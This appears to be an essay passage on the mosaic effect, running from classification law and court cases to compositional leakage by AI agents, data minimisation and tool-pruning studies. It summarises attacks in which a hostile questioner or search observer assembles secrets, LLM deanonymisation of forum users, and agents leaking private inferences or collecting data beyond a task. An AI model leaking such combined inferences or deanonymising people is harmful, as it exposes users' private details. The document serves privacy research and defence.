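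Zeros are not always exactly zero, either. Under the present order, an official with significant doubt has to leave an item unclassified, so many unclassified items probably carry some small risk. If each of the 168 Army units' ratings would cause damage of 0.01 on Quist's scale, the full set would cause 1.68, enough to make it Confidential. No interaction is necessary. Quist himself quotes a 1959 bulletin from the Atomic Energy Commission that describes this problem with shipping and production records. One record shows a trivial quantity, but enough of them show the programme's total output. (The bulletin's solution was to classify enough of the individual records that nobody could assemble the total.)

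In a footnote to his paper, he concedes a further exception, for a system that weighs the risks of releasing information against the benefits. The risks of separate releases may add up while their benefits overlap. For example, ten reports might each carry a risk of 1 and the same benefit of 2, which is that the public learns a programme is behind schedule. Releasing any one of them alone is worthwhile, but releasing all ten carries a risk of 10 for a benefit that is still 2.

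Quist does accept that the damage adds up when information is already classified. On his scale, 100 different Confidential items do as much damage as one Secret item, so in theory a collection of 100 should be Secret. He advises against adopting the rule because it would be unworkable in an office. An employee cleared only for Confidential information might read one report containing 60 Confidential items and another containing 50, and would then possess Secret information without having broken any rule. He also cites a 1982 puzzle about a country that publishes the location of any single missile silo but classifies the full list of 500. The puzzle is whether a list of 23 locations, or of 498, would be secret.

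These are good objections to asking people to keep count, but they are weaker for an agent, because everything it reads passes through software that could do the counting. Someone would still have to choose the limit.

### What the adversary already has

The strongest part of Quist's case is his point that an adversary can gather unclassified facts without help. It doesn't need the arithmetic. Let *P* be everything the adversary already has. The damage that a release adds is then

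*D(S given P) = D(S and P together) − D(P)*.

Suppose A is a packing list showing that missile parts are in container 4471, and B is a schedule showing that container 4471 will be in an unguarded yard on Friday night. Either document alone is useless to a thief, but disclosing both causes damage of 100.

| What the adversary already has | Damage added by A | Damage added by B | Damage added by both |
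|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| B | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If both documents are public, Quist is right that classifying a file containing them achieves almost nothing. If only the yard schedule is public, the packing list was never harmless, and somebody should have classified it. To prevent this kind of error, he tells classifiers to assume that every reader is highly qualified in the field and knows everything the government has already released.

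The main disagreement is over documents that are unclassified but not yet public. Section 1.7(e) would let an official classify a file that contains both the list and the schedule while each continues to circulate separately. That protects against a thief who steals the file, but not one who gets the list from the warehouse and the schedule from the yard. Quist would classify one of the two documents, which protects against both thieves but makes ordinary work harder for everyone who needs that document. Which method is better depends on how easily an outsider can get the separate documents.

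### Pozen's verdict and the case for deference

David Pozen traced the history of the mosaic theory in a 2005 article in the *Yale Law Journal*. He concluded that the theory is essentially valid, but that agencies and courts had applied it in ways that were unfalsifiable, overbroad, open to abuse and at odds with the Freedom of Information Act. He argued, against precedent, that judges should examine agencies' mosaic claims more closely.

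The behaviour of *D* supports the first half of this verdict and helps explain the second. For almost any document A, one can imagine a document B that would make the pair dangerous, so if an agency claims only that such a B might exist, nobody can disprove the claim by studying A. The requester doesn't know what the agency fears, which other pieces the adversary is supposed to have, or who the adversary is.

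Judges have serious reasons to defer to agencies. They rarely know the field, as the *Marchetti* court admitted. An agency that explained in open court how the pieces fit together would reveal the secret it was trying to protect. Wrongful disclosure is also harder to correct than wrongful withholding, since a judge can order a withheld document released later but can't recall one that a foreign government has read.

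After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the government detained hundreds of people and refused to publish their names. It argued that a complete list would show al-Qaeda which of its members investigators had found and which they had missed. An appeals court accepted this argument in 2003 by two votes to one. A complete list could plausibly have revealed this, but detainees could tell lawyers, relatives or reporters that they were being held, so an organised group could probably have learned what had happened to its own members without a list. In a 2002 case about secret deportation hearings, another appeals court rejected similar reasoning, partly because the government could use it to close any hearing.

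I think Pozen has the stronger argument, because judges can examine sensitive explanations in private and so don't have to choose between blind trust and full disclosure. The executive order already requires officials to be able to describe the damage they expect. But it also provides that its rule on doubtful cases creates no rights that a court can review, so a requester has little to enforce.

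### Questions for the designer of an agent's access

A company that uses the mosaic theory to limit what its agents can read can make the mistake Pozen describes. Any two files might reveal something together, so the designer has to name the relationship that needs protecting. A designer who worries about combinations in general will block everything or, more likely, give up and block nothing.

*Halperin v. National Security Council* (1978), another case in Quist's paper, shows why this helps. A requester asked for the titles of the policy studies the council had produced since January 1969, then narrowed the request to the unclassified ones. The council refused because the list would show what had worried the White House and when. The judge agreed but left the requester free to seek an edited list with the titles in scrambled order. Much of the sensitive information was in the sequence and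 the dates, so removing those might have made the titles safe. Similarly, a calendar tool could give the clinic-booking assistant the free hours without the appointment titles that would connect a weekly absence to a course of treatment.

The designer also has to ask whether the pieces are available elsewhere. In *American Friends Service Committee v. Department of Defense* (1987), the department had classified the bulletins that listed its technical reports. An appeals court accepted the mosaic argument in principle but sent the case back for further findings, including whether many of the entries also appeared in a catalogue available in a public library.

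For a company's private files, the answer will often be no. Quist's main objection is then much weaker, because outsiders can't easily gather the pieces and the company controls the software through which the agent reads them. Limiting what one agent may combine can therefore help, but the limit has to account for the trial judge's point in *Taylor*. A user who can't get 168 ratings in one session may get them in 168 sessions, unless the software keeps a record across sessions. If the agent can search the web, *P* includes everything it can find there, and a single internal document may be enough to complete a mosaic.

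Quist's categories assume that a clerk gathers facts and an expert interprets them, so a reviewer can inspect what the expert added. A capable language model does both. Asked only to collect the documents on a project, it may also pick out the reliable ones, point out that two of them mention the same container and explain why that matters. It comes close to the highly qualified, thoroughly informed reader whom Quist told classifiers to imagine, and an employee who has never heard of the project can use it. The model combines the facts inside its context, after the system has checked the last file permission, so a system that approves each file separately cannot prevent the combination.

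The Pentagon is preparing to use AI in classification. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) describes an October 2026 memorandum that orders a small deployment within six months. If the deployment succeeds, the system will become the department's single reference for original classification decisions. Josh Wallin, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, told Lawrence that the risks include faster misclassification. Faster declassification could also make it easier for an adversary to infer sensitive information by combining pieces released separately.

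A model might also find dangerous combinations of facts that human reviewers miss, since it can compare far more documents than they can. But it would need access to all the facts to do so, and its own context could then contain the secret they reveal together.

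## How combined access lets agents reveal what no single source contains

The mosaic effect also occurs in ordinary office data, and an agent connected to several systems can produce it during a routine task. Suppose a company with 6,000 employees accepts anonymous complaints about managers. In one complaint, the writer mentions joining last spring, attending the March sales meeting in Lisbon and later taking parental leave. The personnel file lists 300 people who joined last spring, the travel system lists 240 who went to Lisbon, and the leave calendar lists 200 who took parental leave. Each source alone leaves at least 200 possible writers, but only one name is on all three lists. An agent that can open all three might find that name while adding background to a summary of the complaint.

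This result needs no unusual luck. If the clues are unrelated, the expected number of other employees who fit all three is

5,999 × (300/6,000) × (240/6,000) × (200/6,000) ≈ 0.4

and the chance that nobody else fits is about 67%. A fourth clue that applies to one employee in ten cuts the expected number to 0.04 and raises the chance to 96%. Related clues reveal less. If only new recruits went to Lisbon, then knowing that the writer joined last spring adds nothing to the travel list, and about eight people would fit.

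Latanya Sweeney found that zip code, birth date and gender together single out 87% of Americans. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) cite this finding in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* and test whether agents can identify people from unstructured text. They took 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked their profiles to LinkedIn, summarised each user's posts, removed names and other direct identifiers, and gave the summaries to an agent with web search. The agent named the right person in 226 cases and the wrong one in 25, at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile. People who link their accounts are probably easier to find than people trying to hide, so the success rate would be lower for most pseudonymous users.

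### More sources, many more combinations

With *n* connected sources, there are 2ⁿ − *n* − 1 ways to choose two or more of them.

| Connected sources | Pairs | Sets of two or more |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 11 |
| 6 | 15 | 57 |
| 10 | 45 | 1,013 |
| 15 | 105 | 32,752 |

The clinic-booking assistant's four connections can be combined in 11 ways, and a fifth would add 15 more. Each new source adds more combinations than existed before. A reviewer has to check more than these combinations of sources, because each source holds many items. A mailbox with 1,000 messages and a calendar with 500 entries form 500,000 pairs.

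Almost all of these combinations are harmless, and the risk grows much more slowly than their number. For *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) invented 1,000 people with 17 attributes each, such as citizenship and religion. An agent carried out four tasks for each person, in travel, health, shopping and career learning. Another model then guessed the attributes from the record of tool calls, without seeing the conversation. It guessed 18.0% correctly with no record, 24.2% from the calls to a single tool provider, 26.3% from a whole task and 32.8% from all four tasks. Only 35 of 16,000 guesses at exact identifiers, such as names and phone numbers, were right. Linking sources helps the observer, but many clues presumably overlap or are irrelevant to the attribute being guessed.

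### What counts as compositional leakage

*Compositional leakage* is the mosaic effect in agent systems: someone can infer a secret from several outputs or tool results together, but not from any one of them. Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, defined it for systems of several agents. Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More*, give a more formal version for one agent with several tools. Let *I* be the user's request, *O* the set of tool results and *S* a sensitive conclusion that the task does not require. The case qualifies if

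*(I, {o}) ⊬ S* for every single result *o* in *O*, and

*(I, M) ⊢ S* for some set *M* of two or more results in *O*.

The symbol ⊢ means that a judge has high confidence that the evidence supports *S*, not that the evidence logically proves it. The first line excludes cases in which a single document reveals the secret, which a check on each document could catch. Lahjouji and Colaco make the same distinction in their survey and conclude that controls on individual steps address composition less well than any other kind of leak.

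The remedy depends on who combines the information. In the experiment by Qiao and colleagues, the agent combines it and writes the conclusion into its answer. In the experiment by Patil and colleagues, a hostile agent questions several others and combines their replies. *MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) studies an outsider who sees only an agent's web searches.

| Who combines the pieces | Where the pieces meet | What a defence can control |
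|---|---|---|
| The agent | Its own context | What the tools return and what the agent writes |
| A hostile questioner | The questioner's context | What each agent answers, given what the others have already answered |
| An outside observer | A log of web searches | What the agent sends out |

### When the agent combines the pieces itself

Qiao and colleagues give the example of an assistant that prepares a weekly expense report for its user's manager. The bank statement shows a restaurant charge, and the calendar has a matching lunch. The contacts list identifies a Jason M. as a recruiter at a competitor, and the user's search history includes "non-compete validity". The assistant connects these items and tells the manager that the user may be looking for another job. Nobody has attacked the system, and the rest of the report is fine.

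Their benchmark, TOP-Bench, contains 1,000 invented cases of this kind. For each case, the group started with a sensitive conclusion, based on a collection of 65 laws, regulations and policies, and split it into two to five fragments. They put each fragment in a different tool result, beside information the task requires, and then wrote an innocent request that needs all of those results. Every case offers six tools, at least one of them irrelevant. The model under test picks tools from their descriptions, receives stored results and writes an answer. Two other models judge whether the answer completes the task and whether it states or clearly implies the sensitive conclusion.

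Six models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, completed 98.0% of the tasks on average and leaked the secret in 88.6% of them. GPT-5.4 had the lowest leakage rate, at 86.4%. The average rate rose from 78.7% when the secret was split into two pieces to 93.4% when it was split into five, perhaps because a model that has to draw on five results in its answer has more opportunities to reveal too much.

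Choosing tools more carefully would barely reduce leaks. When the group removed the irrelevant tools for two of the models, those models still leaked in 85.5% of cases, compared with 85.9% with all six tools. These agents satisfied least privilege as it is usually measured, by counting permissions. A tool that returned only the information the task requires, without the additional fragment, might prevent the leak, but the paper tests only ways to make the model leave out the conclusion.

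With reasoning switched off, three different privacy instructions reduced average leakage in four models only slightly, from 89.4% to between 86.7% and 88.0%. Letting the same models reason before answering reduced it to 81.4%. Adding an instruction to report only what the task needs reduced it further to 69.8%, but the share of tasks completed fell from 97.9% to 94.2%. Reasoning can also expose the secret. In 11% of runs without a privacy instruction, the secret appeared in the visible reasoning but not in the answer.

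The group also trained Qwen3-32B, first on 1,500 examples of safe and useful answers and then on 1,800 pairs of a good answer and a bad one. The bad answers leaked the secret, gave unnecessary private details or refused a task the model could have done safely. On 500 separate cases, the share with leaks fell from 78.4% to 64.8%, while the share of tasks completed fell only slightly, from 98.8% to 97.4%.

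These leakage rates are a weaker measure of harm than they seem. In one case, the task is to check whether two records belong to the same support workflow, and the secret is that "the person has packet addressing signals in a network communication trace". Qwen3-32B leaked it by mentioning what a code in the records stood for, which seems unlikely to hurt anyone. In another case, the secret was someone's custody and court record, which is much more serious. The leakage judge saw only the secret and the answer, so it could not take into account who would read the answer. If the only reader is a user who can already open every source, the damage may be small. TOP-Bench is good evidence that models habitually reveal more than a task needs, but Qiao and colleagues say that it does not estimate how often this happens in deployed systems.

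### When a questioner collects the pieces

Compartmentalizing information among several agents, each with its own store, protects a secret only if nobody can question all of them. In an example from Patil and colleagues, one agent knows customers' names, another knows what each customer number bought, and a third knows about insurance claims. A hostile agent combines their replies to learn that John has no diagnosed heart condition but has bought a blood-pressure monitor and a cholesterol test, and infers that he is probably worried about his heart.

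The group wrote 119 scenarios, balanced between those with a sensitive conclusion like this one and those with a harmless conclusion. Both kinds require data from several agents. Qwen3-32B played the questioner, and Qwen3-32B, Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5 played the agents that held the data. In each cell below, the first number is the percentage of sensitive conclusions the questioner failed to reach, and the second is the percentage of harmless conclusions it reached. Higher is better for both.

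| Defence | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning only | 31.1 / 68.9 | 34.1 / 65.9 | 70.5 / 63.6 |
| Estimating what the questioner could infer | 88.8 / 57.1 | 96.6 / 52.9 | 94.2 / 61.6 |
| Voting among the agents | 86.5 / 70.2 | 89.9 / 69.7 | 88.0 / 66.3 |

In the top row, the two numbers for Qwen3-32B add up to 100, as do those for Gemini, so for each model the questioner reached sensitive and harmless conclusions at exactly the same rate. There was no sign that these models distinguished between the two. About a third of the secrets stayed hidden, probably because the questioner sometimes fails at any task.

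In what Patil and colleagues call a theory-of-mind defence, an agent reviews the questions it has received so far to estimate what the questioner could infer, and refuses if the questioner seems to be assembling a sensitive combination of information. This stopped most leaks, but the success rate on harmless requests fell by about 12 percentage points with Qwen3-32B, 13 with Gemini and 2 with GPT-5.

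In the voting defence, the agents share their records of questions and answers and vote on each new request, and one vote to block is enough to refuse it. Even with this strict rule, the questioner completed harmless tasks slightly more often than it did with no special defence. An agent that can see everyone's replies may be better at recognising that the questioner still lacks most of a dangerous combination, and so has less reason to refuse.

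Patil and colleagues conclude that voting offers the best balance, which they measure by averaging the two percentages. Voting wins clearly only with Gemini. With Qwen3-32B, a single agent that voted several times scored 78.7, against 78.4 for the group. With GPT-5, giving each agent a description of the sensitive combination and the history of questions scored 78.0, against 77.2. The test used 119 scenarios, so differences this small mean little.

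The experiment made the attack easier than usual by giving the questioner a correct plan for whom to ask and what to ask for. It also made the defence easier, because the agents' instructions named the dangerous combination and explained that any part of it was fine alone. The agents only had to notice someone assembling a set they already knew about, and an unforeseen combination would be much harder to catch.

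The defences also depend on identifying the questioner. Patil and colleagues did not test colluding questioners, who could divide up the questions much as the trial judge in *Taylor* imagined. Pooling all questioners' histories would help, but anyone who obtained the pooled record could assemble the secret directly.

A questioner may not need factual replies to learn private details about a user. In *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) inferred such details from the choices users' agents made across ordinary requests. The controls that best prevented this also made the agents less useful.

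### When an outsider reads the searches

A research agent may read a company's private files and then search the web for related facts, sending each query to an outside service. Gurung and colleagues assume an observer, such as a search provider or a browser extension, that sees every query in order but not the private files, the agent's reasoning or its final answer.

In one example, an agent searches twice for how much a grocer's online traffic grew in 2020 and finds the answer, 15%, in a private document. It then searches for something else that had a 15% share. No single query reveals the grocer's growth, but an observer who reads them in order can guess it.

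MosaicLeaks contains 1,001 chains of two to seven questions, in which the answer to one question helps the agent find the next. The private documents belong to three invented companies, and the web pages come from a fixed collection. The model StepFun-3.5-Flash served as the observer and also judged the observer's guesses. A run counted as a leak if the observer fully or partly recovered at least one item on a list of private facts.

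Leakage varied widely across six untrained models. GPT-OSS-20B leaked in 42.9% of runs and Gemma 4 31B in 9.7%. Gemma also answered the most chains correctly, so good research evidently does not require revealing searches. An instruction to avoid such searches reduced Gemma's leakage to 1.9% and its fully correct chains from 63.6% to 60.8%. The same instruction had no effect on StepFun-3.5-Flash.

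The most informative part of the study concerns training. Gurung and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good actions and penalises bad ones. One version received rewards only for finding and choosing the right documents. The other also received a penalty for searches that increased leakage. To calculate it, the group trained a classifier to estimate *P*, the probability that a set of queries leaks something private. If *w* is the latest batch of queries and *W* is that batch together with recent earlier ones, the penalty is the larger of

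*max(0, P(w) − 0.5)* and

*max(0, P(W) − max(P(W without w), 0.5))*.

Suppose the new batch alone has a 30% chance of leaking, the earlier queries 55%, and all of them together 85%. The first expression gives zero because 30% is below the threshold. The second gives 0.85 − 0.55 = 0.30, so it penalizes the model for what its latest searches add to the earlier ones, even though they look harmless on their own.

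| Version of Qwen3-4B | Chains answered fully correctly | Runs that leaked | Web searches per chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.7% | 34.0% | 3.8 |
| Trained for the task only | 59.3% | 51.8% | 7.4 |
| Trained for the task and privacy | 58.1% | 6.5% | 5.1 |

Training for the task alone made the model succeed more often but also leak much more, partly because it searched more. The privacy penalty removed most of the leakage and lowered the share of correct chains by 1.2 percentage points. Both expressions mattered, since the model leaked in 15.1% of runs with only the first and in 14.5% with a version that penalised only combinations.

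The trained model kept searching, but it named the company in 16.8% of its queries, down from 42.9%, and included a percentage in 5.3%, down from 17.3%. The group tested it on a company absent from the training data, so it had learned a general habit rather than one name to avoid. A cruder method, which needed no training, was to delete the company's name and other named items already seen in the private files. This cut leakage from 34.0% to 11.6% with no loss of correct answers.

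On 100 of the test chains, a second judge, Claude Opus 4.7, found leaks in 52.0% of runs before training and 14.3% after privacy training, about twice StepFun's figure for the trained model. It also identified what the agent was researching in about three quarters of the runs after privacy training. The training therefore hides private facts much better than it hides the subject of the research, which may also be secret, for example if a company is studying a firm it wants to buy.

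The benchmark is deliberately difficult. It excludes web questions if the agent could easily search for the right page without the previous answer, and the observer sees every search from one task, with no one else's searches mixed in. Both choices probably raise the leakage rates, so the comparison between the two kinds of training is more reliable than any single percentage.

### Secrets that nobody has listed

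All three groups had to know the secret before the test began so they could score the results, but a company's real files do not come with a list of secrets. Patil and colleagues wrote the dangerous combination into the agents' instructions. In MosaicLeaks, StepFun-3.5-Flash compiled a list of private facts for each document, and the classifier behind the privacy penalty received the lists for the documents the agent had read.

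Gurung and colleagues did not have people check whether each fact on that list was sensitive. One of the facts, that 15% of a company's office equipment reached the end of its life in 2023, counts as much as any other. If an observer worked out from the searches that the company was about to close a factory, the benchmark would record no leak unless the closure was on the list. A model trained against such a list may learn to protect trivial figures and still reveal something important.

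The proportion of dangerous requests in the test is also unrealistic. If only 10 in 1,000 requests in a real office were aimed at a sensitive combination, and the rates found by Patil and colleagues still held, the theory-of-mind defence with Gemini would stop about six more leaks than plain reasoning but cause about 129 more harmless requests to fail. With GPT-5, it would stop about two more leaks and cause about 20 more failures. A defence that looks worthwhile on a balanced test can cause too many failures when nearly every request is harmless.

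Better evidence would require real mail, calendars and searches from consenting users, and someone who knows which conclusions those users would object to. Often only the user knows. Lunch with a recruiter is a secret if the user is looking for a job, but not if the two are old friends. An agent could ask about every such lunch, but users would soon get so many requests that they would approve them without reading them.

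## How to define the minimum and find it by experiment

A company that cannot list its secrets in advance can still reduce how many of them appear together in one context by giving the agent only what its task needs. To do this, it needs a way to determine what that is. Decision theory offers a definition, but it comes from a theorem that seems to support the opposite policy of letting the agent read everything.

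### Why an ideal decision-maker never refuses free information

In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why someone betting on a horse should use all the available evidence. I. J. Good replied in 1967 with a proof that free information never lowers the expected value of a rational person's decision. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) shows that the idea was older. Frank Ramsey had proved much the same thing in an unpublished note, Hosiasson published a closely related result in 1931, and Leonard Savage gave his own proof in 1954.

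Suppose the clinic-booking assistant must choose between a Tuesday slot and a Thursday slot. The user has a job interview on one of those days, and without looking at the calendar, the assistant estimates a 60% chance that the interview is on Thursday. A slot the user can attend is worth 10, and a slot that clashes is worth 0.

| What the calendar would show | Chance | Value of booking Tuesday | Value of booking Thursday |
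|---|---|---|---|
| Interview on Thursday | 60% | 10 | 0 |
| Interview on Tuesday | 40% | 0 | 10 |
| Average | | 6 | 4 |

If the assistant books without reading the calendar, its best choice is Tuesday, which is worth 6 on average. If it reads the calendar first, it books whichever day is free and always gets 10, so reading the calendar is worth 4 on average.

The general proof is hardly longer. Let *E* stand for each thing the agent might find, *P(E)* for its probability, and *V(A given E)* for the value of action *A* if the agent finds *E*. The two policies are worth

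deciding now: the maximum over *A* of *Σ P(E) × V(A given E)*

looking first: *Σ P(E) ×* the maximum over *A* of *V(A given E)*

In the first line the agent has to pick one action for all possible findings, while in the second it picks the best action for each. An agent that has seen the finding could still ignore it and do what it would have done without it, so the second line can't be smaller than the first.

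The two are equal when one action is best whatever the agent finds. If no diagnosis in the health record would change the choice of day, the diagnoses have no value for this decision. This precisely defines the information a task doesn't need, but it rules out very little. Anything with even a slight chance of improving the decision has some value, so an ideal agent would seek it.

Blurring information doesn't help an ideal agent. In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell proved that if one signal is a blurred copy of another, nobody can do better with the blurred copy than with the original, whatever their goals.

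The theorem assumes that the agent loses nothing by looking and that looking doesn't change what the actions are worth. Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* gives four cases where more information makes things worse. In the simplest, a reader is choosing between a crime novel and a biography, and would enjoy the novel less after learning who did it. Wheeler describes a received view that apparent exceptions to the theorem involve a hidden downside to learning, and that the problem is an ordinary trade-off once that downside is counted.

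The hidden downside of giving an agent more information is mostly the risk of a leak. Suppose the full health record would improve the booking by 0.1 on the scale above, but reading it creates a 1% chance of a disclosure that does 50 units of harm. The expected harm is 0.5, which is more than the 0.1 benefit, so the assistant should book without the record.

The proof also assumes that the recipient draws the right conclusions from the information and takes the best action. A model that obeys an instruction planted in an email does neither. *GenericAgent* (2026) argues that irrelevant text can also dilute the information a model needs. The two good reasons to withhold information from an agent are that it is risky to hold or that the model handles it worse than an ideal reader would.

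### Fixing the quality and minimising the disclosure

To trade risk against usefulness directly, someone has to put both on one scale, and few people could say how many successful bookings are worth one leaked diagnosis. Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, avoid the problem by fixing the quality and minimising the disclosure:

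maximise *Priv(τ(x; a))* subject to *Util(R(F(τ(x; a)))) ≥ γ*

Here *x* is the user's message, *a* lists what to do with each sensitive item in it, and *τ(x; a)* is the altered message. *F* is the model that answers, *R* is a step that restores hidden details to the answer, and *γ* is the utility threshold, the lowest quality the user will accept.

Lahjouji and Colaco call this approach utility-first and trace it to research on database privacy. Most deployed privacy systems instead fix how much they will disclose and give the best answer possible within that limit. A utility-first rule gives the model the diagnosis if the task can't succeed without it, however damaging a leak would be. The rule can identify unnecessary information, but someone still has to decide whether the necessary information is too dangerous to hand over.

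In Zhou and colleagues' method, the software can *retain* an item such as "New York", *abstract* it to "a city in the U.S.", or *redact* it to a placeholder such as "[GEOLOCATION]". After the model answers an open-ended request, the restoring step puts the original details back, so a letter the model signed with a placeholder goes out with the right name. A redacted item may therefore be essential to the finished work. For example, the clinic's form requires a date of birth, but the model doesn't have to see it if ordinary software can fill in the box.

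Both sides of the formula need a judge. For open-ended requests, GPT-4o compares the answer to the altered message with the answer to the original and returns a pass or fail. For multiple-choice questions, the model must choose correctly five times out of five.

To compare privacy, the group trained a small model to judge which of two versions of a message reveals less. The model agreed with human annotators on 71% of test pairs, and on 89% of the pairs where at least four-fifths of the annotators agreed with each other. The annotators didn't reach that level of agreement on more than half the pairs, so "more private" has no settled meaning here.

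### Searching 27 versions of one message

Suppose someone writes on 26 March: "I rented an apartment in Sacramento, I work for the California Department of Transportation, and I moved out on 2 March. Has my landlord missed the deadline for returning my deposit?" The deadline in California is 21 days. With three sensitive items and three actions for each, the message has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 versions.

The software first has the model answer the original message as a baseline. It then tests each item separately, redacting or abstracting it while leaving the other two unchanged.

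| Item | Abstract version | Redacted alone | Abstracted alone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sacramento | A city in California | Pass | Pass | Still open |
| California Department of Transportation | A California state agency | Pass | Pass | Still open |
| 2 March | March | Fail | Fail | Always retained |

The model can't count to 21 days without the exact date, so every later version retains it. That leaves nine versions.

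In the second stage, the software starts with the most private of the nine, which redacts both the city and the employer. That version fails because deadlines differ from state to state and nothing in the message now identifies the state. The software then relaxes one item by one step, giving two candidates: "a city in California" with no employer, or "a California state agency" with no city. Suppose the comparison model rates the first as less revealing. The software tests it, the answer passes, and the search stops after eight altered versions instead of 27.

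The saving matters more for longer messages, because a message with ten open items would have 59,049 versions. If no version passes, the procedure returns the original message unchanged.

On its own, the first stage would have wrongly suggested that the agent needs neither the city nor the employer. Either can be removed if the other remains, but removing both breaks the task.

### What nine models needed

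Zhou and colleagues ran this search for nine models on 533 messages from four datasets. ShareGPT and WildChat contain real conversations with chatbots, MedQA contains medical exam questions, and CaseHOLD contains questions about court rulings. The table gives the share of sensitive items in each category for six of the nine models.

| Model | Redacted, open-ended | Abstracted, open-ended | Retained, open-ended | Redacted, multiple-choice |
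|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 8.6% | 5.7% | 97.1% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 79.6% | 10.0% | 10.5% | 91.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.8% | 11.2% | 14.0% | 97.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.9% | 12.0% | 18.1% | 91.7% |
| EXAONE Deep 32B | 60.4% | 17.4% | 22.2% | 75.0% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 19.3% | 11.0% | 69.7% | 32.1% |

People evidently tell chatbots far more than the chatbots need. Redacting or abstracting the details also hid them fairly well. When two other models tried to guess the hidden items from the altered messages, they recovered 3–8% of the redacted items and 6–15% of the abstracted ones, depending on the dataset.

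Zhou and colleagues conclude that more capable models can manage with less information, but the evidence is weaker than the gap between 85.7% and 19.3% suggests. Most of that gap comes from a single model with only half a billion parameters. Among the other eight, GPT-4.1 nano tolerated more redaction than the much larger Claude Sonnet 4, and EXAONE tolerated less than a model under a quarter of its size. A very weak model may also change its answer whenever the wording changes, in which case the judge would report a failure that wasn't caused by missing information.

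The multiple-choice results are probably too favourable because the group kept only questions that all nine models had answered correctly five times in a row. This favours easy questions and questions that appeared in the models' training data, which a model may answer from memory without needing details such as the patient's age.

The group then asked each of the nine models to choose the actions directly, without any search, and compared their choices with the search result for GPT-5.

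| Category | Disclosure compared with the search result | Does the answer pass? | Counted as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overshare | More | Either | Failure |
| Undershare and fail | Less | No | Failure |
| Undershare and pass | Less | Yes | Success |
| Fit | The same | Yes | Success |

Oversharing was the most common outcome and accounted for nearly every case on MedQA. The models tended to abstract items they could have redacted, even when the instructions stated that redaction protects more.

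Zhou and colleagues suggest that models may not know what information they need. Their test shows this directly only for GPT-5. For the other eight models, it measures how well they guess GPT-5's needs, which may differ from their own. The search also failed to find the minimum in the "undershare and pass" cases, where a version that hid more than the search result still worked.

Other studies have also found that AI systems take more information than a task needs. In *Minim* (2026), general-purpose models that had to pick out the parts of a web page needed for a task kept 26% to 35% of the page's parts. A model trained for the job kept about 12% and scored almost as well at preserving what the task required. *PrivacyPeek* (2026) tested ten agents and found that those that completed more tasks generally collected more data outside the task's scope.

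### Switching tools off

A message is a fixed piece of text, but an agent gathers its own information through tools. The equivalent experiment is to take a tool away and see whether the agent still finishes. Luo, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, define the necessity of a tool as a difference between two probabilities:

*necessity = P(success with the tool on) − P(success with the tool off)*

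with the task and the set of other available tools held constant. Because the agent runs in a sandbox, a simulated environment that resets before each attempt, the experimenter can measure both probabilities directly.

In one case, an assistant with 47 tools has to find a failed software release in the logs and file a bug report. With every tool available, it succeeded 93% of the time. Without the tool that reads files from cloud storage, success fell to 5%, so that tool's necessity is 0.88. Removing the tool that creates bug reports reduced success to 8%. Removing the command terminal made no measurable difference, although the assistant had used it in 31% of runs. Without the terminal, it read a copy of the logs in cloud storage instead.

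An administrator who looked only at usage records would have kept the terminal, which is one of the most dangerous tools an agent can have. Those records show which tools an agent uses when all of them are available. A better way to read them may be to look for tools that appear consistently across successful runs, as *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) did. About 95% of the tool sets it identified could not be replaced by the remaining tools.

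With 47 tools there are more than 140 trillion possible sets, so Luo and colleagues trained a model to predict success from the task description and the available tools. They allowed 512 sandbox runs per benchmark and favoured sets that were uncertain, risky or small. The model's accuracy depended on how many tools they removed.

| How to judge what a task needs | Accuracy with one or two tools removed | Accuracy with 60% to 80% of tools removed |
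|---|---|---|
| Count how often the agent uses each tool | 66.8% | 55.4% |
| Ask the model | 72.1% | 64.9% |
| PRISM's trained predictor | 88.7% | 81.4% |

Because PRISM removes 78% of the tools, the 81.4% in the last column is a better guide to the accuracy that matters in use than the paper's headline figure of 88.7%.

A separate permission list for every task would be impossible for anyone to review, so PRISM next compresses the tasks into a few roles, each with its own list of tools. It looks for the roles that minimise

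*I(Z; X) − β × I(Z; Y) + λ × (expected number of tools, with dangerous ones counting extra)*

*Z* is the role, *X* is the record of a run and *Y* is whether the run succeeded. The quantity *I* measures how much knowing one variable tells you about another. The first term penalises roles that follow every detail of individual runs, the second rewards roles that preserve what success depends on, and the third penalises access. Luo and colleagues vary *β* to get more or fewer roles, and stop where adding roles no longer helps much. This gave 6.7 roles on average.

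If several tool lists work about equally well, the final step is to choose among them by calculating each one's *blast radius*, the share of all dangerous tools that an attacker could reach after taking over one tool.

The tests covered 325 tasks and 160 tools from three public benchmarks. Compared with an agent that had every tool, PRISM reduced the average number of tools from 45.7 to 9.9 and the blast radius from 100% to 15.9%. The success rate fell from 79.4% to 78.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. In one benchmark's 486 attacks with planted instructions, the agent carried out at least one dangerous action 6.1% of the time, down from 58.2%. Most of the remaining failures involved tasks that required permission to change something.

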